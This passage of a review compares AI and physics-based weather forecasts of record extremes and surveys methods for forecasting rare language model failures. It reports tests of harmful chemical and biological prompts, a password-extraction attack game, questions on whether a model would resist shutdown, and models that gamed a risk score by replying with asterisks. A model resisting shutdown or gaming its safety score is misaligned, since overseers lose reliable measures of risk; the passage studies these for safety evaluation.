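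Later work suggests that forecast accuracy is an even weaker guide to physical realism. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained AI models to run the weather backwards, and one reconstructed the past with useful accuracy up to 6.5 days back. Physical equations can't do this in practice, because small errors grow very quickly when the equations are run in reverse. The researchers also compared versions of an existing model, Pangu-Weather, that advance the weather in steps of different lengths. Small errors in the one-hour version grew more like those in physical models, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. They didn't test extreme events, but the result suggests that choosing a model by its forecast score can favour the less physically realistic one.

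### A rainfall generator that went further

A more recent experiment had a different result. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, which generates possible hour-by-hour rainfall for storms over southeast Texas. They set a cutoff for the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity and removed all 96 storm sequences beyond it from training, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017.

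StormGen then generated 32 versions of each withheld storm, many of which fell beyond the boundary. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak intensity, and this share didn't fall systematically for more severe storms. The model also generated 64 continuations of Harvey from a single hour of its rain. These lasted between 32 and 96 hours, while the rain lasted 71 hours in the available record.

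This shows that a generative model can produce storms beyond a limit set on its training data. But the researchers had set StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict one from the state of the atmosphere. StormGen's limit also applied to combinations of duration and intensity, and a new combination may be easier to produce than an intensity beyond anything in the data. The result is encouraging for engineers who need severe scenarios to test flood defences, but it is little evidence of whether a model would forecast another storm like Harvey.

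### What the design leaves open

Sun and colleagues removed Categories 3 and 4 along with Category 5, so the strongest storms their models trained on were Category 2. The models' failure on Category 5 storms doesn't show that a model trained on storms up to Category 4 would also fail. Models may well be able to forecast events slightly more extreme than any in their training data, and a series of experiments with narrower gaps could show where forecasts begin to fail. Hurricanes may also be harder to forecast this way than other extremes, since the researchers say that milder examples might be enough for some other kinds of extreme weather.

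It is also uncertain how newer or larger models would behave. Sun and colleagues chose the 2022 model FourCastNet because it was publicly available for training and took much less computing power to train than its successors. They expect the same weakness in other AI weather models, which learn in the same basic way, but call this speculation. Newer models that generate a range of possible forecasts are less prone to smoothing. *Beyond the record* (2026) also disputes that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes, using evidence from real record-breaking weather, which a later section covers.

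*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three of these newer models on 178 tropical cyclones and reports several improvements in cyclone forecasts. Such tests are the right way to measure a finished model's performance, but they don't show whether it extrapolates, because its training data may already contain equally strong storms. Testing that would require training a newer model from scratch several times without such storms. This costs more for larger models, so the largest are the least likely to be tested this way.

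## Forecasting failures that no test has shown

The weather experiments tested whether a model can predict extreme storms after learning only from milder ones. Developers face a similar problem in predicting a model's failures. The model may not fail in any of their tests, but they still have to use those tests to judge how badly it could fail in use.

The main difficulty is that developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of prompts (the requests people type), but in use it may answer billions a day. By the rule of three, even 1,000 tests without a failure can't rule out a rate of 3 million failures per billion prompts. Larger tests help, but they can still miss rare failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, by Schwarzer and Niekum, gives an example in which one prompt in a hundred million triggers a failure. A test of a million prompts then has a 99% chance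 of including no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion prompts will include about a hundred.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to forecast rare failures from a small test in which none occurred.

### From near misses to a forecast

A test that records only pass or fail doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. A chatbot that refused a dangerous request may have had a 1% chance of answering it, or a chance of one in a billion. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*, p. One way to estimate it is to sample many replies to the same prompt. For one particular reply, they can calculate the exact probability by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive token.

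They then turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability of 1% gives a score of −1.5, 50% gives 0.4 and 99% gives 4.6. The score has no upper limit, so one can extend a line through the scores however far without forecasting a probability above 1.

Next, they take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate how rare each one is. Among 1,000 test prompts, the highest score is roughly a one-in-1,000 event, the second highest a two-in-1,000 event, and so on. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, they fit the line

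log S(ψ) = aψ + b

to these ten points. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. For a deployment with n prompts, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert the result back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from the exponential case of extreme value theory, since the logarithm of an exponential is linear. Jones and colleagues expect an exponential tail partly by analogy with training, where a language model's loss falls as a power of the amount of computation. Trying more prompts and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for the worst prompt might fall as a power of n. This is an intuition, not a proof, so the case for the method depends on how well it works.

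### A worked example

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test prompts has a 1% chance of causing a failure, and the fitted line has a slope of −2 and passes through that prompt's score. How likely is the worst prompt in a deployment 1,000 times larger to cause a failure?

Log S has to fall by log 1,000, which is 6.91. The slope is −2, so the score rises by half as much, from −1.53 to 1.93, which corresponds to a probability of 86%. Equivalently, −log p shrinks by a factor of 1,000^(−1/2), from 4.6 to 0.146, and e^(−0.146) is 0.86.

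| Number of prompts | Worst prompt if the slope is −2 | Worst prompt if the slope is −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 23% | 7.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 86% | 44% |

The 86% applies only to the single worst prompt. By the same line, about one prompt in 44,000, or about 23 in the million, would have a failure probability above 50%. The table also shows that the forecasts depend heavily on the slope, which the method estimates from only ten points.

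Over many prompts, a failure can become likely even if no single prompt is likely to cause one. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk by drawing scores at random from the test results and the extended line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, all meant to extract harmful information. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each were to give a specific harmful answer. They then used a small set of prompts to forecast the highest probability in a larger set.

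Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, the figure was 72%. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so the misses must have been large. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 2,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute difference was below 0.02.

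A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they give developers false confidence.

A model can word the same harmful answer in many ways, so the probability of one exact sentence is a narrow measure. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. They looked at cases where no test prompt had a failure probability above 50% but a later prompt did. The forecast had been above 50% in 75% of these cases.

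The researchers also tested prompts that weren't attacks. They wrote about 100,000 sets of standing instructions, of the kind that might make Claude 3.5 Sonnet a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts based on a normal curve. When no test prompt had produced a bad choice with a probability of 50% or more, the errors were closer together, at 14 points for their method and 18 for the normal curve. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may also differ from what it would do in practice.

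None of these tests extended the line more than 1,000-fold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of prompts with only "slightly more extrapolation". That seems too optimistic, because going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a million-fold extension, twice as far on the logarithmic scale as anything they checked. A slight bend in the tail matters more the further one extends the line.

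### Two assumptions and how they fail

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind the forecast. One is a *log-linear tail*, meaning the line stays straight up to the deployment size.

Forecasting rare scores by adding a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in rarity can give values that are too high or too low. Suppose the scores follow the standard normal distribution. One in 100 exceeds 2.33 and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09, a difference of 0.76. Adding 0.76 for each further tenfold increase gives 5.4 for the level exceeded by one in a million, but the true value is 4.8. If the scores are lognormal instead, one in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 1,000 exceeds 22. The same method gives 57, about half the true value of 116.

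The second assumption is that the test set is *representative*, meaning that it includes the kinds of input that will score highest in use. This can be false even if the test prompts are a random sample. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains an unusual text format that gets past a chatbot's refusals. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of a million prompts will include about 100. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and a line through them describes only ordinary prompts, even if the points fit it closely.

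Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their score was based on the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and repeated each forecast 200 times with different prompts. For all eleven, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, it was too low by a factor of 5 to 246. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to forecast.

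These forecasts used only 44 test prompts. The size of the test can affect whether a forecast is too high or too low. When a similar score was used for one of the smallest models, and the deployment was ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was too low when based on 1,000 test prompts but too high when based on 25,000. So a developer can't fix the problem by always adding the same safety margin.

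### Where the error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error, the forecast minus the actual highest score, into

noise + curvature − missing kind,

plus a remainder that is small for some tails but not for others. The noise comes from the luck of which prompts are in the test and the deployment. It has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, and it would be there even if the tail were perfectly straight. With ten points, it makes the forecast too high on average, because the method treats the highest test scores as slightly less rare than they typically are. This may explain why Jones and colleagues got forecasts that were too low only 34% of the time.

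Curvature can make the forecast too high or too low, as in the normal and lognormal examples. A missing kind of input makes it too low. Both effects depend on the model, because the same prompt can be harmless for one model and disastrous for another.

### Training a model to be forecastable

If a model's scores on common inputs carry no information about its scores on rare ones, a better forecasting method that uses only the common inputs won't help, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment". They fitted the line to the test scores, measured how far the highest deployment scores were from it, and adjusted the model to reduce the squared error.

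The researchers tried this in two settings that they had built so the ordinary forecast would fail. In a password game, a small language model is told to keep a password secret, and users try to extract it. Especially effective attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually has none and a deployment of 891 usually has at least one. In a gridworld, a simulated agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts contain traps. The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on passwords and layouts held out of training.

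| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the forecast, leave the model alone | under 6 | 6 |
| Train the model only to perform better or more safely | under 6 | 15 |
| The same, then correct the forecast | under 6 | 26 |
| Train the model to be forecastable | about 60 | 14 |
| The same, then correct the forecast | about 75 | 52 |

In the password game, the typical error fell from a factor of more than 50 to less than 2. The gridworld result is less impressive because ordinary training to perform better reduced the error just as much, and the new method did better only after the correction.

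The gains also varied between runs, from a 6-fold to a 3,820-fold reduction in squared error in a harder version of the password game with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The method still requires large tests, because training needs deployment-sized sets of scored inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to be most useful for developers who will later need many forecasts from small tests.

### Predictable but not riskier

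A model can become easier to forecast by becoming worse. If the forecast is too low, training can reduce the error by making ordinary prompts riskier, which raises the forecast. This happened in a password-game run without a safeguard, where the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from 11% to over 50%.

The safeguard is an *improving-only mask*. For each score, training calculates which direction of change would make the forecast more accurate. The mask allows the adjustment if that direction is down and blocks it if it is up. Because all scores depend on the same internal numbers, lowering one can still raise another, even with the mask, so Schwarzer and Niekum measured the risk again after every experiment. In the password game, training with the mask lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

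Such a large drop makes the result harder to interpret. Training had squeezed the highest scores closer together, which makes any forecast of them more accurate whether or not the tail is straighter. When the researchers discounted this effect in the harder password game, the squared error was about five times larger than before training. They treat that figure as a diagnostic because the effect can be discounted in other ways. A developer who mainly wants a safer model may not care why the forecast improved, but the training would change the model substantially, which is a drawback for a developer who wants to keep it as it is.

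A gentler version, designed for that second developer, penalises any score that rises above its original value and limits how much the spread of the highest scores can change. It reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in the harder password game and 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts, and most of the reduction remained after the discount.

A risk score is also a measured target, so training against it can go wrong in the ways described earlier. In the first runs on toxic prompts, the forecasts improved dramatically, but the models that Schwarzer and Niekum checked had stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks. The score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could improve it by starting with an asterisk instead of an offensive word. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for their method. In the password game, they checked whether the trained model had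 merely learned to leak the password later in its reply. Across 8,064 sampled replies, a model with 4 billion parameters leaked it 388 times before training and never afterwards.

### Importance sampling

Engineers can also make rare failures common enough to count. In *importance sampling*, they draw test inputs from an altered distribution that contains more of the risky ones, then give each failure less weight to make up for it. If p(x) is how often input x occurs in use and q(x) is how often it occurs in the altered test, then

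failure rate = average over the altered test of [p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if x causes a failure, otherwise 0).

Suppose a certain phrase occurs in one prompt in 100,000 and causes a failure 20% of the time, and nothing else causes failures. The true failure rate is two in a million, and 10,000 ordinary tests have a 98% chance of finding no failure. If engineers put the phrase in half of the 10,000 test prompts instead, they will see about 1,000 failures. They then weight each failure by the phrase's normal frequency divided by its frequency in the tests, which is (1/100,000)/(1/2), or 0.00002. The weights add up to about 0.02, and dividing by 10,000 tests gives an estimated failure rate of about two in a million.

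The method works this well only if the engineers know roughly which inputs cause failures. If a second phrase they don't know about also causes failures, their altered test will probably contain no example of it, and the estimate won't include those failures.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on very small language models. They estimated how often random inputs would make a model produce a particular token, for tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true values by running each model on about 4 billion random inputs per type of text, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs. Two forms of importance sampling, which used the model's gradients to find inputs more likely to produce the token, did better than methods that extrapolated from the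 model's internal activity. The extrapolation methods, except the simplest, clearly beat plain random sampling.

This ranking depends partly on how one scores the estimates. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero, for which Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the correct answers, which nobody has in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models with an error measure that is defined for zeros. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling frequently found no triggering input. The best extrapolation method from the earlier study never returned zero but tended to overestimate.

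Parulekar and Liu added a method that splits a rare event into a chain of more common steps. Nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each, for example, make a one-in-a-billion event. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. It did best or tied for best in most comparisons that penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the method that overestimates did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. For a catastrophic failure, an estimate that is ten times too high is usually better than one that is ten times too low.

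The probability of a real failure is harder to estimate than that of a single token, because real failures involve whole replies or long sequences of actions. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues that uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of full harmful replies, drawing samples from a version of the model deliberately made unsafe. That method estimates the risk for one fixed prompt, so it doesn't predict which prompts people will send.

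### Deliberate search

Developers often look for failures directly instead of estimating how likely they are. In *red-teaming*, people or programs try to make a model misbehave, and developers can then train it on the failures they find. Unlike a forecast, a search can prove that a failure is possible, and it gives engineers a concrete case to fix.

But a single failure is weak evidence about how often such failures will happen. As Jones and colleagues point out, a search can find failures too rare to matter in use and miss common ones by looking in the wrong place or getting stuck. Wu and Hilton show that red-teaming can become importance sampling if one can calculate how likely the search was to try each input, but most searches by people don't allow that calculation.

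Some failures are practically impossible to find by search even though their probability is easy to calculate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that converts its input into a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit code, but the chance that a random input will do so is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. For this reason, Wu and Hilton remain interested in estimates based on a model's internal activity, even though importance sampling gave better results.

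Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing severe failures may do harm even during a test, which is one reason they prefer to extrapolate from near misses. The harm is minor when a chatbot swears, but it could be serious when an agent has access to real computers or money.

### When a shock changes the inputs

A forecast from today's inputs extends test results to more prompts of the same kind, so it does not cover a shock that changes the inputs. Jones and colleagues state that they studied changes only in the number of prompts, not the kind.

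Engineers who test a bank's chatbot on 1,000 questions from an ordinary month can forecast its worst answer among a million ordinary questions. If a rumour then starts a run on the bank, 10,000 frightened customers may ask about things that hardly anyone asked about before. The forecast doesn't apply to their questions, even though there are only a hundredth as many as it covered.

Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect of a milder change. When the test contained only the gentlest kind of attack on the password and the deployment contained the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 5,000 instead of about 60. Training with the same mismatch removed most of the increase, but it required examples of the new attacks in advance, and they say they did not test a shift that nobody had anticipated.

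They also prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by common measures of average difference, such as the KL divergence, while their worst cases are arbitrarily far apart. In their construction, changing two inputs in every n is enough, where n is the number of inputs in the deployment. With a million inputs, that is 0.0002% of them. A forecast may therefore be badly wrong even if the new inputs are similar to the old ones overall.

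Engineers can allow for some shifts if they can put an upper bound on how much more common high scores become. If a shock makes every high score at most ten times as common, they can forecast for a deployment ten times as large. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for the worst of a million prompts from 86% to 95%. The adjustment does not correct any other errors in the forecast, and it requires a trustworthy bound. No such bound exists if the shock brings a kind of input that never occurred before, because multiplying its earlier frequency of zero by any number still gives zero.

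Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during use so that it reflects changes in what people ask. That should work for slow drift, but in a shock the system has to answer the first new prompts before they can be used to correct the forecast.

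## Working systems measured in record weather and in the pandemic

Researchers can learn more about how AI systems handle unfamiliar conditions by measuring working systems during real extremes. They need many cases and, for comparison, a second system that faced the same conditions. Weather forecasting provides both, because local records fall somewhere on Earth almost every day, and AI models and physics-based models forecast the same weather.

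### Record heat, cold and wind in 2020

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, which solves the equations of atmospheric motion. Each AI model produces a single forecast from a given starting state.

A heat record was a temperature above every value in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Cold and wind records were defined the same way. The researchers divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells, checked each one twice a day throughout 2020, and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records were about one case in 1,100, so they had little influence on a model's average error.

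Across all cases, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), but Pangu-Weather didn't. All three predicted wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times. However, HRES predicted record heat, cold and wind better than all three at nearly all lead times. Its advantage was largest for the next few days and smaller beyond five days. The pattern was the same for 2018.

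The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too mild, as if each place had a soft upper limit near its old record, and they predicted too few records. HRES also underestimated record heat and wind, but by much less, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

These counts exaggerate how much independent evidence there is. One heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells and on several days in a row. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with only the largest exceedance per cell and month, and HRES still performed better at almost all lead times. This removes most of the repetition in time, but the same heatwave is still counted in many neighbouring cells.

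The researchers also classified each forecast as record or no record and found that the AI models' classifications were positively correlated. They concluded that the models tend to err on the same events, perhaps because they learned from the same data. The correlation alone doesn't show this, because two models also agree when both are right. Suppose a record falls in 1% of cases, and each of two models predicts half of the records, independently and without false alarms. Their classifications would have a correlation of about 0.5 even though their misses are unrelated. A better test would measure how often one model misses a record that another has missed. Shared errors are still plausible, since the models trained without strong storms all failed together.

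### The forecaster's dilemma

If researchers test forecasts only on days when a record fell, someone who predicts a record every day will look excellent. This is called the *forecaster's dilemma*, because forecasters can score better by exaggerating the chance of an extreme than by forecasting honestly.

The same kind of test also makes sound forecasts look worse the more extreme the event is. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 35 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 38 °C. A model that minimises squared error should forecast the mean, 35 °C. The table shows how this forecast performs on days that break the record.

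| Record broken by at least | Chance of such a day | Average temperature on such days | Average error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 6.7% | 38.9 °C | 3.9 °C too low |
| 2 °C | 0.6% | 40.6 °C | 5.6 °C too low |
| 4 °C | 0.02% | 42.5 °C | 7.5 °C too low |

The error grows almost linearly, even though the forecaster knows the true distribution. *Beyond the record* therefore argues that growing underestimation alone doesn't show that AI models have a ceiling.

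This explains the growing errors better than it explains why HRES did so well. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that the original comparison was unfair. The AI models estimate the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES is a single physical simulation, which may overshoot that average, and testing only on observed records favours forecasts that overshoot. Their argument seems only partly right. In the example, a single run of a perfect physical model would be a random draw from the same distribution. On days that turned out to break the record, such draws would still average 35 °C, because they are made before the outcome is known. They would be just as biased as the forecast of the mean, and their squared error would be larger because they also scatter. So HRES must have had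 some other advantage, such as better information, a tendency to forecast too warm or more favourable data for scoring.

Zhang and colleagues checked for the dilemma in two main ways. They compared *precision*, the share of forecast records that happened, with *recall*, the share of actual records that the model forecast. A model that predicts records all the time has high recall but poor precision. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than the AI models.

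They also selected cases by forecast instead of by outcome, using only those in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate. This selection avoids the dilemma but leaves far fewer cases and covers only one of the AI models. That version of GraphCast should have had an advantage, though, because engineers had adjusted it on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

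### Which data count as the truth

Not every grid cell has a thermometer, so researchers score forecasts against reconstructions of the weather. ERA5 is one such reconstruction, and the starting state of each HRES forecast is another. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring AI models trained on ERA5 against ERA5, and HRES against its own starting states. This avoids penalising a model for differences between the two reconstructions, but it means that the AI models and HRES are scored against different data.

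*Beyond the record* repeats the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scores every model against both. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in forecasts two days ahead, for records identified in ERA5.

| | Heat, scored on ERA5 | Heat, scored on HRES data | Wind, scored on ERA5 | Wind, scored on HRES data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
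| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat records, HRES ranks last when scored against ERA5 and first when scored against its own data. Evaluators following the usual practice would compare its 0.87 with GraphCast's 1.42 and declare HRES the clear winner. The ranking reverses in the same way for cold records. The two reconstructions also differ in which records were broken. On this grid, ERA5 has 7,754 heat records in 2020 and the HRES data have 4,102, but only 2,548 are in both.

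For wind, HRES has the smallest error whichever data the researchers use, so this part of the original finding is much firmer. The one exception is that the AI models do better on ERA5 when the researchers include only cases in which HRES and an AI model both forecast a wind record.

### Newer models that forecast a range

Newer AI models produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. Weather services have long done this with physics-based models. ECMWF's ensemble has 50 members, each starting from a slightly different state. If 10 of the 50 predict a record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%.

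The *Brier score* measures the quality of such probabilities. It is the average of (p − o)² over all days, including those without a record, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and exaggerating the chance of a record worsens the score. If records fall on 1% of days, always forecasting 1% gives a score of 0.0099, and always forecasting 100% gives 0.99.

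Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, a version of GenCast and FGN (also called WeatherNext 2), with ECMWF's ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, FGN's Brier score for heat records was 24% lower than ECMWF's, and GenCast's was 21% lower. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than any of the 50 forecasts in ECMWF's ensemble, while 9–17% were hotter than any forecast in FGN's.

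During the heatwave on 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than every member of ECMWF's ensemble had predicted, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

Part of ECMWF's problem was a bias that forecasters could remove. Wessel and colleagues corrected its ensemble statistically, using its errors from 2018 and 2019, and the share of heat records that exceeded every member's forecast fell to 9–16%. The correction improved the Brier score of its three-day forecasts by 14%, but they still trailed those of both AI models.

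These results again depend on the reference data. The AI models won throughout when scored on the HRES data, but the results were mixed on ERA5, so the researchers also scored the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. FGN's Brier score for station records was 10% lower than ECMWF's at 72 hours and 19% lower at 84 hours. This is the best evidence that the newer models are better at predicting record heat. But 50–52% of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's. Some of these misses occur because a grid cell is an average over many square kilometres. Still, a city that planned only for the hottest AI forecast would have been underprepared for about half of the station records.

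*Beyond the record* also tests AI ensembles in 2022, and looks at records broken by a wide margin. It compares four of them with ECMWF's, using a score that takes in both the probability of a record and its size:

∫ (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz, taken over all z above the old record.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature is at most z, x is the actual temperature, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. If the temperature does not set a record, the integral penalises any probability that the forecast gave to a record.

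Two days ahead, the AI models' scores on heat records were 18–34% better than ECMWF's. For temperatures more than two standard deviations above the old record, the advantage rose to 55–62%. The study based the standard deviation on how much each month's highest temperature varied from year to year. This larger advantage, which looks like the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found, rests on just 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave.

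Most of the improvement also came from days when nothing extreme happened. ECMWF's ensemble predicted these very large exceedances about eight times as often as they occurred in ERA5, so an AI model could gain a lot by giving fewer false alarms. On the 28 actual cases, FGN did 18% worse than ECMWF's ensemble on a score of the whole forecast distribution. For cold, however, all four AI models did better than the ensemble on the 203 actual cases beyond the same margin. Results for wind were mixed, with one model ahead of ECMWF's ensemble at every margin and lead time and another behind it throughout.

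The Brier score has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, a forecaster who always says that a record is impossible scores 0.0100, hardly worse than the 0.0099 for a forecaster who gives the correct probability. Scores that cover every day solve the forecaster's dilemma, but they can hide how a system performs on the few days that matter most, so researchers also need separate results for those days.

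These studies also don't show that AI models can extrapolate. The models may have learned from similar weather elsewhere, as with the rain in Dubai. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits to extrapolation, but show that any such limits didn't make the AI forecasts of record heat worse than ECMWF's.

### Hurricanes: location and strength

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* covers 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. The researchers turned the storm positions in each ensemble into a map of probability density p. The score is −log p at the storm's actual position, averaged over the forecast, so a lower score means the ensemble gave more probability to the right place.

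For 2025, 41 of the 53 storms could be scored. FGN did better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of these (around 37 storms), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 77% to 97% if the storms are independent. The average scores were 12.13 for FGN and 13.06 for ECMWF, so FGN typically gave about 2.5 times (e^0.93) as much probability density to the storm's actual position. The operational version of GenCast beat ECMWF on 78% of the storms. In the earlier seasons, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat ECMWF on 68% of 106 storms, but it typically gave only about 20% more density to the actual position.

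The researchers kept a storm only if each model had at least ten members that produced it at five or more of the same lead times, so a storm that one model largely failed to produce doesn't count against that model. However, FGN also did better on a separate measure that covers all 53 storms. On average, 79% of its members produced a storm that matched the real one, compared with 66% of ECMWF's. The study started from storms known to have become hurricanes, so a model that turned too many tropical disturbances into hurricanes would not have scored worse for those false alarms.

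Up to medium lead times, FGN and GenCast both predicted peak winds that were too weak, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The AI ensembles were also too narrow, and the actual wind was too often stronger than in any of their members. Such a forecast can correctly predict where a hurricane will hit an island but misjudge how much damage its winds will do.

The training data may be part of the cause, because ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Engineers trained FGN and GenCast on ERA5 and then fine-tuned them on HRES data, which has stronger storms, but the models' storms stayed closer in strength to those in ERA5. Both models did get the relationship between wind and pressure about right, with stronger winds in storms with lower pressure. The rank correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.88 in the HRES data. Rank correlation is a less demanding test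 than the physical law that FourCastNet's storms broke, because it compares only the order of the storms, not how much the wind strengthens as the pressure falls.

The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in live operations in 2025. According to the National Weather Service, the center tested them with partners before using any for operational decisions. That year's Atlantic season had three Category 5 hurricanes, the second-highest number on record. In *Forecast Verification Report*, the center's review of the season, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted Atlantic storms' positions 12 to 72 hours ahead slightly better than the official forecasts did. The official forecasts beat most other models. Errors in predicted strength were above the five-year average, partly because so many storms intensified rapidly. The center's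 forecasters predicted rapid intensification better than the models they consulted.

AI models can forecast hurricane winds without underestimating them. DeepMind's hurricane model learned from 45 years of cyclone records as well as general weather data, according to *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) by Local 10, a Miami television station. Local 10 reported that the model led the preliminary 2025 rankings for both location and strength. ECMWF's AI model had excellent location forecasts that season but essentially no skill at predicting strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The two models differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the cyclone records caused the difference in strength forecasts. By September 2026, DeepMind's model was again the most accurate on location, according to Local 10's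 *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

### How far the results agree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when forecasts of a hurricane's location and strength are judged separately. A hurricane's path depends mainly on the large-scale winds around it, which can be ordinary even when the storm is unprecedented, so a model can predict the path from familiar patterns. But AI models trained only on general weather data still fall short in predicting unprecedented peak winds.

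The type of model also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested three models that each give a single forecast, while the more favourable results come from ensembles. Leonardo Olivetti, a climate researcher who wasn't involved in the work, called the three models an "older generation" in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). Zhang and colleagues had expected ensembles to have similar problems because they learn from the same ERA5 data. That prediction looks wrong for record heat in 2022, at least in comparison with ECMWF's ensemble.

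But nobody has shown that producing a range caused the difference. The newer models also have different designs, and some were trained on more recent data. The studies also used different years, and ECMWF changed its own model between them. A cleaner test would train one design twice, once to give a single forecast and once to give a range, and compare both versions on the same records.

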